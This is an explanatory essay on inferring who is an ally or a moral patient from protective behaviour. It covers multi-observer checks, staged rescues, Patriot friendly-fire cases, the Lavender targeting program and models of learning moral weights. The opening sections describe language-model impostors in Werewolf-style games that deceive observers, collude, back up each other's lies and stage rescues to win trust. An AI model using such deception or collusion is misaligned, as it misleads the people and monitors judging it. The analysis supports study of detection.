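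Several observers can cross-check each other. Suppose an impostor fools each of three observers 30% of the time, and each observer recognises a true ally 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and all three must agree, an impostor is accepted only 2.7% of the time, but a true ally is accepted 73% of the time, down from 90%. Three copies of the same program would probably be fooled together, so copies add little. The training results above suggest that observers should differ, since deception that worked on Gemma did not work better on Qwen3.8. Observers should also judge separately, because if they confer first, one fooled observer can mislead others who trust it, as trusted accusers did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

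### Rescues staged by two agents

All of these checks assume that the threat is real. Two impostors can stage a rescue in which one attacks C and the other steps in. Neither the rescuer nor C is in real danger, so the impostors might lose only 1, while a true ally loses 2 by facing a real attacker. If trust is worth 5, a staged rescue earns the impostors 4 and a real one earns an ally 3. By the choice formula, seeing a rescue then lowers the probability that the rescuer is an ally from 50% to 49%. Requiring repeated rescues makes this worse. If the robot requires three, a true ally would lose 6 to gain trust worth 5 and so gives up, while the impostors lose only 3 and carry on.

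Ahn and colleagues found that their impostors used related tactics, sometimes sacrificing a teammate to look innocent, backing up each other's lies or inventing groups of witnesses. Colluders start with an advantage because they know whom to coordinate with. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) gives this as a reason why werewolves gained from adapting their strategy during play. Colluders can also be among the observers. When two of the five remaining players are werewolves, they need to persuade only one villager to win a vote.

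Enemies who coordinate can leave traces. According to SC2Mafia Wiki, if one player votes against another without evidence and two more suddenly join in, all three may be mafia. The robot could likewise check whether the same attacker turns up whenever G is nearby, whether the attacks ever do any damage, and whether G also protects C from attackers G has no connection with. It would need to record who posed each threat as well as who stopped it. Two impostors who staged a single rescue and then kept apart would leave no such pattern.

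## Weapon systems that classified aircraft and people as hostile by their behaviour

An observer can also mistake a friend for an enemy when nobody is pretending. Early on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The pilot had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions.

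The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

### A descent that looked like an attack

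Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to identification signals. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as soon as it began descending towards the runway. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known missile threat from Iraq.

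The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to that base. A program that inferred goals by inverse planning could have included the runway among the aircraft's possible destinations. At first this would have done little to distinguish a landing aircraft from an attacking missile, because both can descend towards a battery, but their paths would have separated later. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had held their fire.

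The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their army training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. They also knew little about what else was in the sky. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

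### What silence meant

The electronic challenge is called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). A ground station or aircraft sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but it did not have the Mode 1 codes.

The Tornado did not answer in Mode 4, and the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any challenge during the mission. Ground staff had tested its IFF before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The RAF had a procedure for returning without a working IFF, but the crew could not follow it because they did not know theirs had failed.

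Silence is stronger evidence of a missile when friendly aircraft rarely fail to reply. If missiles never reply and one friendly aircraft in 50 also fails to, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 50, but if one in five fails, it multiplies them by only 5. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier training exercises. Silence in Mode 4 was therefore weaker evidence than the battery's procedures assumed. Silence in Mode 1 was no evidence, because the battery could not interrogate aircraft in that mode. A working Mode 1 check might not have saved the Tornado, because the power failure could have disabled both modes, but the board judged that the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

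### What the investigators recommended

The RAF board made 12 recommendations, including research into how Tornado IFF systems fail and closer coordination between flight planners and those who run operations. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every kind of failure.

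The American panel looked at the whole campaign. Patriot batteries had shot down a second coalition aircraft after classifying it as a ballistic missile, which brought the deaths to three. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. The panel recommended fixing Mode 4, sharing radar information better between air defence systems and giving operators more control over the largely automatic system. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, so that friendly aircraft could be recognised by where they flew even if their transponders had failed.

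More human control does not always prevent mistaken attacks. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew misread the track and reported that it was descending towards them. This differed from what happened in 2003, when people trusted a wrong label.

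Friendly fire has continued since then. A US Navy ship shot down a friendly jet over the Red Sea in December 2024, and *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators blamed rushed training and failed equipment. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of three American fighters in March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* points to a Kuwaiti pilot instead of a ground battery. A former pilot told the magazine that anyone who gets no friendly code should then identify the aircraft by eye. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that another American pilot had to eject near the strait on 4 December 2026, after what the US military calls "incorrect targeting"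 by a US aircraft.

### One hostile track in a thousand

Even a very accurate classifier will flag mostly harmless tracks if hostile ones are rare. Suppose that one radar track in 1,000 is hostile, and that a classifier catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 9% of the 1,098 flagged tracks are therefore hostile.

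The same classifier gives very different results when enemies are more or less common.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Share of flagged tracks that are hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 2% |

Patriot crews faced conditions close to those in the last row. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the first 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, which the Defense Science Board describes as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friends to enemies. If each of about 60 Patriot units had observed every flight, they would have made nearly 2.5 million observations. One mistake per million observations would then have been enough to shoot down two or three friendly aircraft.

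A second check helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. If another test of the same quality also flags the track, the probability that it is hostile rises from 9% to 91%. A crew trained to trust the software adds little as a second check, because it will usually agree with the label on the screen.

### Firing or waiting

It can be right to fire at a track that is probably friendly. If 9% of flagged tracks are hostile, about ten friends are flagged for every enemy. For firing at every flagged track to do less harm than holding fire, an enemy that gets through must do more than about ten times as much harm as shooting down a friend. A Tornado carries two people, while a ballistic missile could kill hundreds, and in 2003 the coalition feared chemical warheads.

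Patriot's record against real missiles is the best argument for automatic defence. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The panel counted eight clear successes and one probable success, and no missile caused damage or deaths. A crew that had to telephone headquarters about each missile might have let some through. The panel accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but found such a system poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The right setting can therefore change within a night. If one track in ten is hostile during a mass attack, 92% of the flagged tracks really are hostile, so the crew has good reason to let the software fire. An hour later, when the only traffic is aircraft coming home, the same setting would mostly shoot down friendly aircraft.

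Crews can also wait before firing. Suppose, for illustration, that 9 of 100 flagged tracks are hostile missiles and the crew could wait another ten seconds before firing at each track. By then the software would have recognised 80% of the friendly aircraft, but the delay would let one in 20 of the missiles through. Waiting would spare about 73 friendly aircraft and let through about half a missile on average, so it would be the better choice unless one missile did more than about 160 times as much harm as one mistaken shot.

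The crew that fired on the Tornado were protecting themselves, since an anti-radiation missile attacks the radar. They could have switched the radar off, which often makes such a missile miss, but they would then have stopped watching for the ballistic missiles they were there to intercept.

### Scoring people by how they live

An air defence crew has to judge an aircraft from a few minutes of flight. Armies also judge people from months of data on where they go, whom they contact and when, often called a "pattern of life". *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, reported that the Israeli military had used a program of that name to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

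Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Lavender program had marked as many as 37,000 people, including low-ranking suspects, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers knew that about 10% of the markings were errors. Strikes often hit the marked men at home at night, with their families, because the army could find them most easily there. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", reported when the men had arrived home.

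Legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe Lavender's scoring in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview about their study of the system. Each person in Gaza gets a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group or be close to one. Officers then choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

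Human Rights Watch (2024) found technical details in a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer, who described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The program uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. It starts with data about people whom the army already considers militants, looks for features they share, and searches the rest of the population for people with similar features. It gets no list of confirmed civilians, so it has no reliable examples of innocent people who live like militants.

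The features Lavender uses probably include being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Human Rights Watch infers this from a 2021 book by the commander of the same intelligence unit, and notes that nobody outside the military can see which features the system actually uses.

War can also make such features nearly useless. Suppose that in peacetime 60% of militants and 6% of other people change phones or addresses within a year. A change then multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by 10, which raises a starting probability of 2% to 17%. After bombing and evacuation orders, 90% of militants and 80% of everyone else might have moved or lost a phone. A change would then raise the probability only from 2% to 2.2%, but a program that had learned from peacetime data would still raise it to 17%.

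### What the military disputes

The Israel Defense Forces deny that software chooses their targets. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Under its rules, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised officer must approve the identification, and a commander must decide on the strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. A person's presence in the database may not be the only reason to attack.

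These rules and the officers' account could both be accurate. A rule that requires human judgement does not show how much judgement people exercised when they had thousands of names to get through. The officers may not have seen every later check. The military made that argument in October 2026 in reply to *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers. Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* that the military said most of them had worked only on the early intelligence stages, before other officers planned and approved the strikes.

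The film adds testimony but is not fully independent of the original report, because Yuval Abraham wrote the report and co-directed the film, which draws on his earlier articles. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the 24 interviewees talk about different subjects and so do not confirm each other's accounts, and that the filmmakers did not seek the military's response before release. The filmmakers have said they verified their sources' identities and the cases they described, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026).

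Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use it to find information about suspected militants, but they disagree about how much weight officers gave it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, points out that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. The 10% error rate comes only from the officers and may be too high or too low.

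### What a 10% error rate would mean

According to Ynetnews, the officers said that the intelligence unit had checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions, judged the program 90% accurate and then received approval to use it widely. The remaining 10% cannot be the same kind of error rate as the 1% in the radar example, which was the share of harmless tracks that the classifier wrongly flagged. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so a program that wrongly marked 10% of them would have marked some 220,000 people, far more than the 37,000 reported.

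It must mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked, or one in ten, were not militants. That is only about one in 600 of Gaza's civilians, so a program could classify nearly all civilians correctly and still put thousands of them on a list of suspects.

The 90% figure also applies only to the threshold that the unit tested. If officers lowered it and added 10,000 people, of whom 60% were militants, the number of people wrongly marked would rise from 3,700 to 7,700, but the approval would still rest on a sample that was 90% accurate. If checkers accepted a loose connection to an armed group as confirmation, the true error rate was higher than the sample showed.

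Checking that the person is male would do little to catch these mistakes. It could at best halve them, if half of the people wrongly marked were women, and it would remove almost nobody if the program had mostly marked men.

### Civilians, fighters and doubt

The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and they may not attack someone for resembling a militant. They may attack a civilian only while that person takes a direct part in hostilities. This includes firing a rocket or carrying ammunition to the person firing it, but not sympathising with an armed group or being related to a member. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, soldiers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, and lawyers dispute how far this rule binds countries outside it.

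Members of an organised armed group are harder to classify. The IDF treats anyone identified as a member of such a group, such as Hamas's military wing, as a lawful target. On the Red Cross's narrower reading, soldiers may attack at any time only those members whose continuing role is to fight. A score for being in or close to a group does not show whether someone meets either test, because a cook, a cousin or a clerk may be close to many militants without fighting. Human Rights Watch adds that scoring everyone creates a presumption that some people are targets, whereas the law presumes they are civilians.

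No rule sets how probable it must be that someone is a fighter before soldiers may attack. They need enough evidence to satisfy a reasonable person that the target is a fighter, and they must do what is feasible to check. If a flagged track were a person, a 9% chance that they were hostile would fall far short. It is less clear whether 90% would be enough, and that may depend on whether there was time to find out more.

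### Surrender, rescue and a guarded door

Fighters also gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A soldier who surrenders has not changed sides and may still hope that his comrades win. Other soldiers must spare him because he has stopped fighting, so a program that classified people only as friend or enemy would have no category for him.

To recognise surrender, a machine has to understand a message that people send in many ways, such as raising their hands, waving a shirt, dropping a rifle or lying down. A man walking towards a position with something white in his hand might be surrendering, carrying a child's blanket or pretending to surrender. Inverse planning does not help much, because someone walking forward to surrender moves like an attacker until he does something that only one of them would do. A drone also cannot take anybody prisoner. The man may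 not know where to go or whether anyone has understood him, and if he then runs for cover, his movement looks like escape.

Helping the wounded is hard to classify for a different reason. An observer could correctly infer each rescuer's intention and welfare weight and still not know whom the law protects. Suppose a medic, a neighbour and a fighter's armed comrade each run into a street and drag the injured fighter behind a wall. They have the same goal and may care about him equally. Yet soldiers must not attack the medic or the neighbour, while the comrade is generally still a lawful target. The injured man is protected once he can no longer fight, so firing at the comrade could also kill someone whom soldiers must spare.

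An armed man at a door may be a father afraid of looters or a sentry guarding a weapons store. The moved-threat test would identify both as protectors, since both turn to face whoever approaches, but it would not show whether the man is protecting his family or weapons. The Red Cross's reading is that a civilian who uses force only to defend his family from looters is not taking a direct part in hostilities.

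The observer's presence makes this harder, because the man may be guarding against the approaching soldier or drone. If 95% of sentries and 90% of frightened fathers would raise a gun towards an approaching patrol, seeing a man do so multiplies the odds that he is a sentry by only 1.06. The gesture matters to the patrol's immediate safety, and soldiers may defend themselves, but it provides almost no evidence of whether he belongs to an armed group. If the patrol stopped or moved back, it would see whether he followed or stayed with his family.

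### Who pays for each kind of error

The argument for speed is much weaker when the target is a man asleep at home. A ballistic missile will land within minutes, whereas the army can usually keep watching a suspect. If it waits, he may escape or take part in a later attack. That risk can be large if he is a commander planning an assault, and small if he is a low-ranking member. A mistaken strike kills him and may kill his family.

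A strike on a correctly identified militant can still kill his family. The harm a targeting program can do therefore depends on how many civilian deaths commanders accept as well as on the program's accuracy. The film's sources described permission to kill up to 20 civilians for a junior militant. The military rejected this figure. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, it replied that its civilian casualty thresholds determine when a more senior commander must decide, and that the filmmakers had mistaken them for permission to kill a fixed number of civilians. It said the actual thresholds were much lower but did not give them.

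Supporters and critics also draw opposite conclusions from the speed of such tools. In a statement quoted by the NZ Herald, the military argued that compiling information more effectively had reduced harm to civilians. Harm could fall per strike, however, while the total rises. If a tool halved the civilian deaths per strike but let an army carry out five times as many strikes, two and a half times as many civilians would die. Ben Daniel (2026) makes this argument about Gaza in an opinion essay, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. He adds that the law examines attacks one at a time, so one can learn little about the overall toll from thousands of approvals. Neither side has published figures showing what would have happened without the tools.

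An army also has less reason to investigate and correct mistakes that kill people on the other side. When Patriot shot down the Tornado, the victims belonged to the same coalition as the battery, and the RAF board could study the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses. Fabian reports that the Israeli military says its assessments of strikes have led it to review hundreds of incidents, but outsiders cannot compare these with Lavender's markings. If officers recorded a wrongly marked man as a militant killed, the program could learn from his data as a confirmed example and become more likely to mark his neighbours.

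## Learning whose welfare counts by watching whom others protect

So far the robot has watched rescues to learn about the rescuer, but it could also use them to learn about C. If several people go out of their way to protect C, a newcomer might conclude that it should protect C too. Children face a similar problem, because adults seldom tell them how much one person's welfare should count against another's, and societies differ on the answer. Some societies consider hiring a brother over a stranger corrupt, while others consider it a duty.

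Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that children infer the answer from the choices they see. In their model, people don't store a separate number for everyone they know. They give weights to six principles, which cover themselves, their kin, their group, people with whom they have a mutual tie such as friendship, members of a wider cooperative community, and all people. The weights add up to 1 and determine what each person prefers:

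utility = w(self) × own welfare + (1 − w(self)) × total over others of (care for them × their welfare)

care for someone = attachment + sum of the weights of the principles that apply to them

Here w(self) is the weight on oneself, and attachment covers any feeling that the principles don't explain, such as love for an outsider. The formula is recursive because one person's utility contains another's. An extended version also includes the other person's concern for third parties, so someone who cares about C cares a little about C's cat.

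Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.25 to kin, 0.15 to her village and 0.1 to everyone. Her care for a sister in the village is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.5, for another villager 0.25, and for a stranger 0.1. λ is her care for another person divided by her care for herself, which is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 1, so these are also her values of λ. An observer who knew her weights could predict how she would treat someone she had never met, but a list of her λs towards her acquaintances would not be enough.

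### From two rescuers to a stranger

The learner infers people's weights from their choices, using the choice formula and Bayes' rule. It also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, scattered around a group average, which it infers at the same time. This hierarchical model lets the learner use the choices of some members to predict those of others.

An example with illustrative figures shows how. Ana and Ben, from the same village, each pull C out of a river. The learner wants to know whether Dora, a villager it has never observed, would rescue a stranger from elsewhere. It starts out treating three village norms as equally likely: caring about nobody else, about fellow villagers or about everyone. Eight villagers in ten follow the norm, and one in ten holds each of the other attitudes. As before, people step in with probability 0.6 if they have a reason to care and 0.05 if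 they don't.

| What the learner has seen | Chance that Dora rescues a stranger, if C is a villager | The same, if C is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 23% |
| Ana's rescue | 27% | 37% |
| Ana's and Ben's rescues | 29% | 46% |

If C is a villager, Ana's and Ben's rescues fit a norm of caring only about villagers as well as they fit a norm of caring about everyone. Even a hundred such rescues would leave the chance of the broader norm below 30%. If C is an outsider, Ana's rescue is evidence for the broader norm, and Ben's makes it less likely that Ana is just an exception.

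Ana and Ben might also have been friends with this particular outsider. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors point out that a few kind acts towards another group can come from impartiality, or from strong loyalty to one's own group plus a few personal friendships outside it. The village might also expect people to attempt a rescue whatever they feel. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people separate norms from desires. They told American volunteers about a diner who left a tray on the table, or a walker who dropped litter, and a witness who might object. The volunteers thought a norm against the act was less likely to exist after someone broke it, and more likely again if the witness objected. If a bystander who walked past C would have been scolded, the rescues are weaker evidence that anyone cares about C.

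Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors tested the learner on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. In some of the choices it observed, an agent could give up some welfare so that another agent gained more. In others, the agent decided which of two others would benefit. After 500 to 2,000 such choices, the learner had good estimates of the weights of its kin and its own group, whom it observed most often, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. The simulated agents followed the model's own formula, so this shows that the method can work but not that children use it.

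### How the learner sets its own weights

A learner that knows what others value need not value the same things. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors suggest two ways it might set its own weights. In external alignment, the learner moves its weights towards those of the people it cares about, and further towards those it cares about more. If it cares three times as much about its mother as about its uncle, and she gives strangers a weight of 0.1 while he gives them 0.5, it gives them (3 × 0.1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.2. Adopting its mother's values may then lead it to care about her neighbours, whose weights also begin to influence its own.

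Magid and Schulz (2017), in *Moral alchemy*, found a related effect in two experiments. When people believed that a loved one cared about a behaviour more than they did, they judged it more morally important and were more likely to expect third parties to see it as wrong.

Internal alignment can produce values that nobody yet holds, because the learner changes its principles to fit its attachments, whereas external alignment can only mix existing values. Huckleberry Finn has learned to give little weight to Black people, but he becomes attached to Jim, who is escaping slavery. Suppose Huck starts with Ana's weights and knows four outsiders, including Jim. His care is 0.5 for Jim and 0.1 for each of the others, while his principles imply 0.1 for all four. The average, 0.2, is the weight that best fits his feelings. He can reach it by moving 0.1 from his group to everyone, which leaves his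 care for his own group unchanged and doubles his care for outsiders he has never met. He could also remove the conflict by weakening his attachment to Jim or by deciding that Jim is an exception.

The researchers simulated many generations of agents, and in each generation some agents became attached to someone besides their caregiver. When a quarter of agents formed these attachments at random, it took no more than three generations for a society that had mostly valued kin and group to value everyone. When agents became attached mainly to those they met often, the same change took about ten generations. With internal alignment switched off, the society's values hardly changed.

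A society that already valued everyone did not narrow its concern when its members became attached to their own group. The researchers call this a "moral ratchet", but it holds only for positive feelings. An agent that came to hate an outsider narrowed its principles in the same way that Huck widened his, because internal alignment makes a learner consistent but does not prevent it from being cruel.

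### Dilemmas about self-driving cars

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar model to real answers from Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The site had collected over 30 million answers by October 2017. The researchers described the characters by features such as "old", "doctor" and "non-human", and gave each respondent a weight for each feature. They assumed that the weights of people in one country vary around a national average, and estimated both the individual weights and the average for 99 Danish respondents.

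The model learned from eight of each respondent's answers and then predicted the other five. Its accuracy improved as the sample grew from 4 respondents to 128, but the accuracy of a version that treated each respondent separately did not. In a sample from the United States, people took longer over dilemmas for which the model's prediction was close to even.

The respondents gave up nothing by answering, so their answers are weaker evidence of concern than a rescue. The website's designers had also decided which characters could appear, so the model could estimate how much people valued a doctor or an animal on the road, but not how much they valued anyone the designers had left out.

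### Learning from how things turn out

People may also learn whom to care about from their own experience. Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, propose that people raise the weight they give to a kind of person when considering that person's welfare turns out better than they expected, and lower it when it turns out worse. The simplest rule of this type is

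new weight = old weight + learning rate × (outcome − expected outcome)

Suppose a shopper gives strangers a weight of 0.2, has a learning rate of 0.05 and expects a deal to be worth 1. If the deal turns out to be worth 3, the weight rises to 0.3. If the seller takes the money and disappears, making the deal worth −2, the weight falls to 0.05.

Spiteri and his co-authors simulated market societies, where agents gained by cooperating with strangers, and non-market societies, where they gained by exploiting them. The simulations reproduced two findings about real people, both described in Spiteri's *How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers* (2026). In 15 small-scale societies, people who depended more on markets gave more money to anonymous strangers. When a researcher dropped nearly 1,000 stamped letters across 188 Italian towns, people in towns with more employment were more likely to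 post them, whether the addressee had an Italian or a foreign name.

The simulations show that such learning could produce these patterns, but not that it did. They also assume that markets reward kindness towards strangers. Chen and Reinhart's *Markets and Morality* found mixed effects in an experiment that randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In low-income countries, paying workers by tournament led the more productive ones to donate more to charity and the less productive ones to donate less.

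If people do learn this way, a robot that copied the weights they give others would partly be copying how rewarding those others had been to deal with. The shopper's bad experience lowers the weight for every seller of that kind, although the honest ones did nothing wrong and even the cheat can suffer. What people learn depends heavily on what they count as a good outcome. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026) announces a talk in which Lieder presents evidence that people give distant others more weight after attending to how their own past actions affected those others. Such learning could extend concern to someone who has nothing to offer in return.

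### Money, sheep and statues

None of these models can show that C is a moral patient. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors start from a list of agents who each have a level of welfare, and the learner works out only how much others care about each agent's welfare. If someone put a bank vault on the list, the learner would treat the guards' vigilance as concern for the vault's welfare.

The inference from protection to moral status needs two further premises: the protectors must be acting for C's own sake, and they must be right that C has interests. A farmer who guards sheep from wolves and later sends them to slaughter fails the first premise, although the sheep can suffer. Before the Taliban blew up the Buddhas of Bamiyan in 2001, people around the world tried to save them. Their concern was a good reason not to destroy the statues, but it was the people, not the statues, who could suffer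 from the loss. According to *Moral Status*, a being has moral status only if it has interests and others have obligations to it based on those interests, and paintings and cars have no interests.

Protection can also come from a duty to someone other than the one protected. A person who holds what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* calls an "indirect" theory, such as Kant's, may rescue a neighbour's dog for the neighbour's sake. To a bystander, this would look the same as a rescue for the dog's sake.

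Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, ran an experiment in which protectors could be wrong about the second premise. They asked 300 Americans to play a cooking game in which one player had a much shorter walk to the onions and could pass some to the other. Passing an onion took time that the helper could have spent scoring points. Many players helped because they thought their partner was a person, but it was a scripted program. An observer who inferred from their help that the partner had welfare would have made the same mistake as the players.

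### Beings that nobody protects

A being without protectors may still matter. Fish caught far out at sea, orphans and people whom a whole society despises may have nobody to step in for them. A learner that relies on others' protection will overlook them, and external alignment will lead it to keep doing so. Even the broadest principle in the model of Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors covers all people but no animals, so an animal would count only through someone's attachment to it.

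Oliveira and colleagues also trained AI agents on records of the cooking game. An agent trained on one cultural group's play learned to share about as much as that group did on average. In the first round, players who identified as Latino passed 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and players who identified as White passed 0.14. The difference was reliable only in that round, and players who then received help for one minute roughly doubled their own sharing. The agents had therefore learned a habit that people could quickly change. If a group had never passed onions to a certain kind of player, an agent trained on its records would have had no example of it.

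People who could speak up for a being may have a reason not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, many who accept a moral line between humans and animals want to justify practices that cause animals pain and death. People who profit from a practice would probably not protect its victims even if the victims mattered, so their inaction is weak evidence about the victims' moral status.

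Suppose, for illustration, that the robot comes across an unfamiliar kind of being and gives it a 50% chance of being a moral patient.

| What the robot observes | Chance if it is a moral patient | Chance if it is not | Probability that it is a moral patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone protects it | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Nobody protects it | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| Someone protects it at a real cost and with nothing to gain | 5% | 0.5% | 91% |

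Seeing others protect a being is moderate evidence that its welfare counts, because people also guard their property. A lack of protection is very weak evidence that its welfare doesn't count, because most beings, including most whose welfare counts, have no protector.

### Protection at the protector's expense

The last row of the table gives the best defence of the inference. As in the example of the injured water carrier, self-interest is a poor explanation when people keep protecting something useless and are worse off for it.

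A protector's sacrifice isn't enough to show that C's welfare counts, since soldiers have died for flags. The robot should also look at whether the protector adjusts their behaviour to what is good for C. In the biblical story of Solomon, two women claim the same baby, and the king proposes to cut it in half. One woman offers to give the child up so that it will live. Someone acting for a ward's sake may let it go, whereas an owner wants to keep it. A keeper who releases a healed hawk gives similar evidence, but a collector who locks a painting in a safe does not.

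Protectors who live with C may also have learned things that the robot doesn't know, such as what frightens C, what calms it and how to tell when it is in pain. This is the main reason to take their behaviour seriously, so the robot can learn less from a stranger's rescue than from a carer's. The cooks in Oliveira's experiment gave up points for their partner, but they knew nothing about it beyond a few movements on a screen.

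Several protectors are stronger evidence than one only if they reached their views separately. If each independent protector doubles the odds that C is a moral patient, five of them raise a probability of 50% to 97%. If four of them adopted the attitude of the fifth, as external alignment predicts in a close family, the robot has only one piece of evidence and should raise the probability only to 67%. A whole society's agreement can likewise come from a few influential people.

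### Including without excluding

If seeing a protector raises the probability that C is a moral patient, then looking for one and finding none must lower it, as the table shows. So another reply, that a cautious machine should treat protection as a reason to include a being but never treat its absence as a reason to exclude one, is inconsistent as a rule about probabilities.

The policy makes better sense as a rule about action. Suppose hitting a moral patient is 20 times as bad as steering around C. The robot should then steer around anything with more than a 5% chance of being a moral patient, so a fall from 50% to 47% would not change its decision. The lack of a protector would change the decision only for a being very close to 5%, and the robot could then collect other evidence, such as how the being behaves.

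Caution still has drawbacks. A robot that gave full weight to everything people protect might save a statue before a child. Someone could also hire guards for a shop-window dummy to make the robot slow down or turn back, much as two impostors can stage a rescue. The robot can limit both problems by giving whatever people protect some consideration until it knows more, without deciding from protection alone how much its interests count against others'.

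### What people value and what has value

The most general objection is that watching whom people protect cannot settle whose welfare counts. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that a machine that learns only from human behaviour learns what people value, and that nothing about what is right follows from this. Few people are always honest, for example, but this does not make dishonesty ethical. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect human values doesn't help, because people have condoned slavery and racism.

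They apply the argument to the Moral Machine model. They see nothing wrong with it as a summary of a culture's preferences. But if a culture gave less value to an ethnic minority, cars built on its preferences would too. Leaving ethnicity out of the dilemmas doesn't solve the problem, because the model would then be inaccurate about the culture, and the designers would have made an ethical choice without defending it.

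A supporter of the inference could answer that the robot treats protection as evidence that C matters, not as what makes C matter. It assumes only that people are more likely to protect C if C matters. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker raise a difficulty for a similar argument about learning from the intuitions of professional ethicists. Knowing whether ethicists are reliable requires an independent way to tell which answers are right. Likewise, nobody could measure the 20% and 10% in the table without first deciding which beings are moral patients.

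They propose using ethical principles to set the conditions for moral status and observation to check whether a being meets them. A robot could start from the principle that any being that can suffer matters for its own sake. If C's carers loosen a strap whenever C flinches, and C then settles, that is some evidence that C can suffer and so, by the principle, matters for its own sake. Protection would then be evidence about C's capacities, which people can also investigate in other ways.

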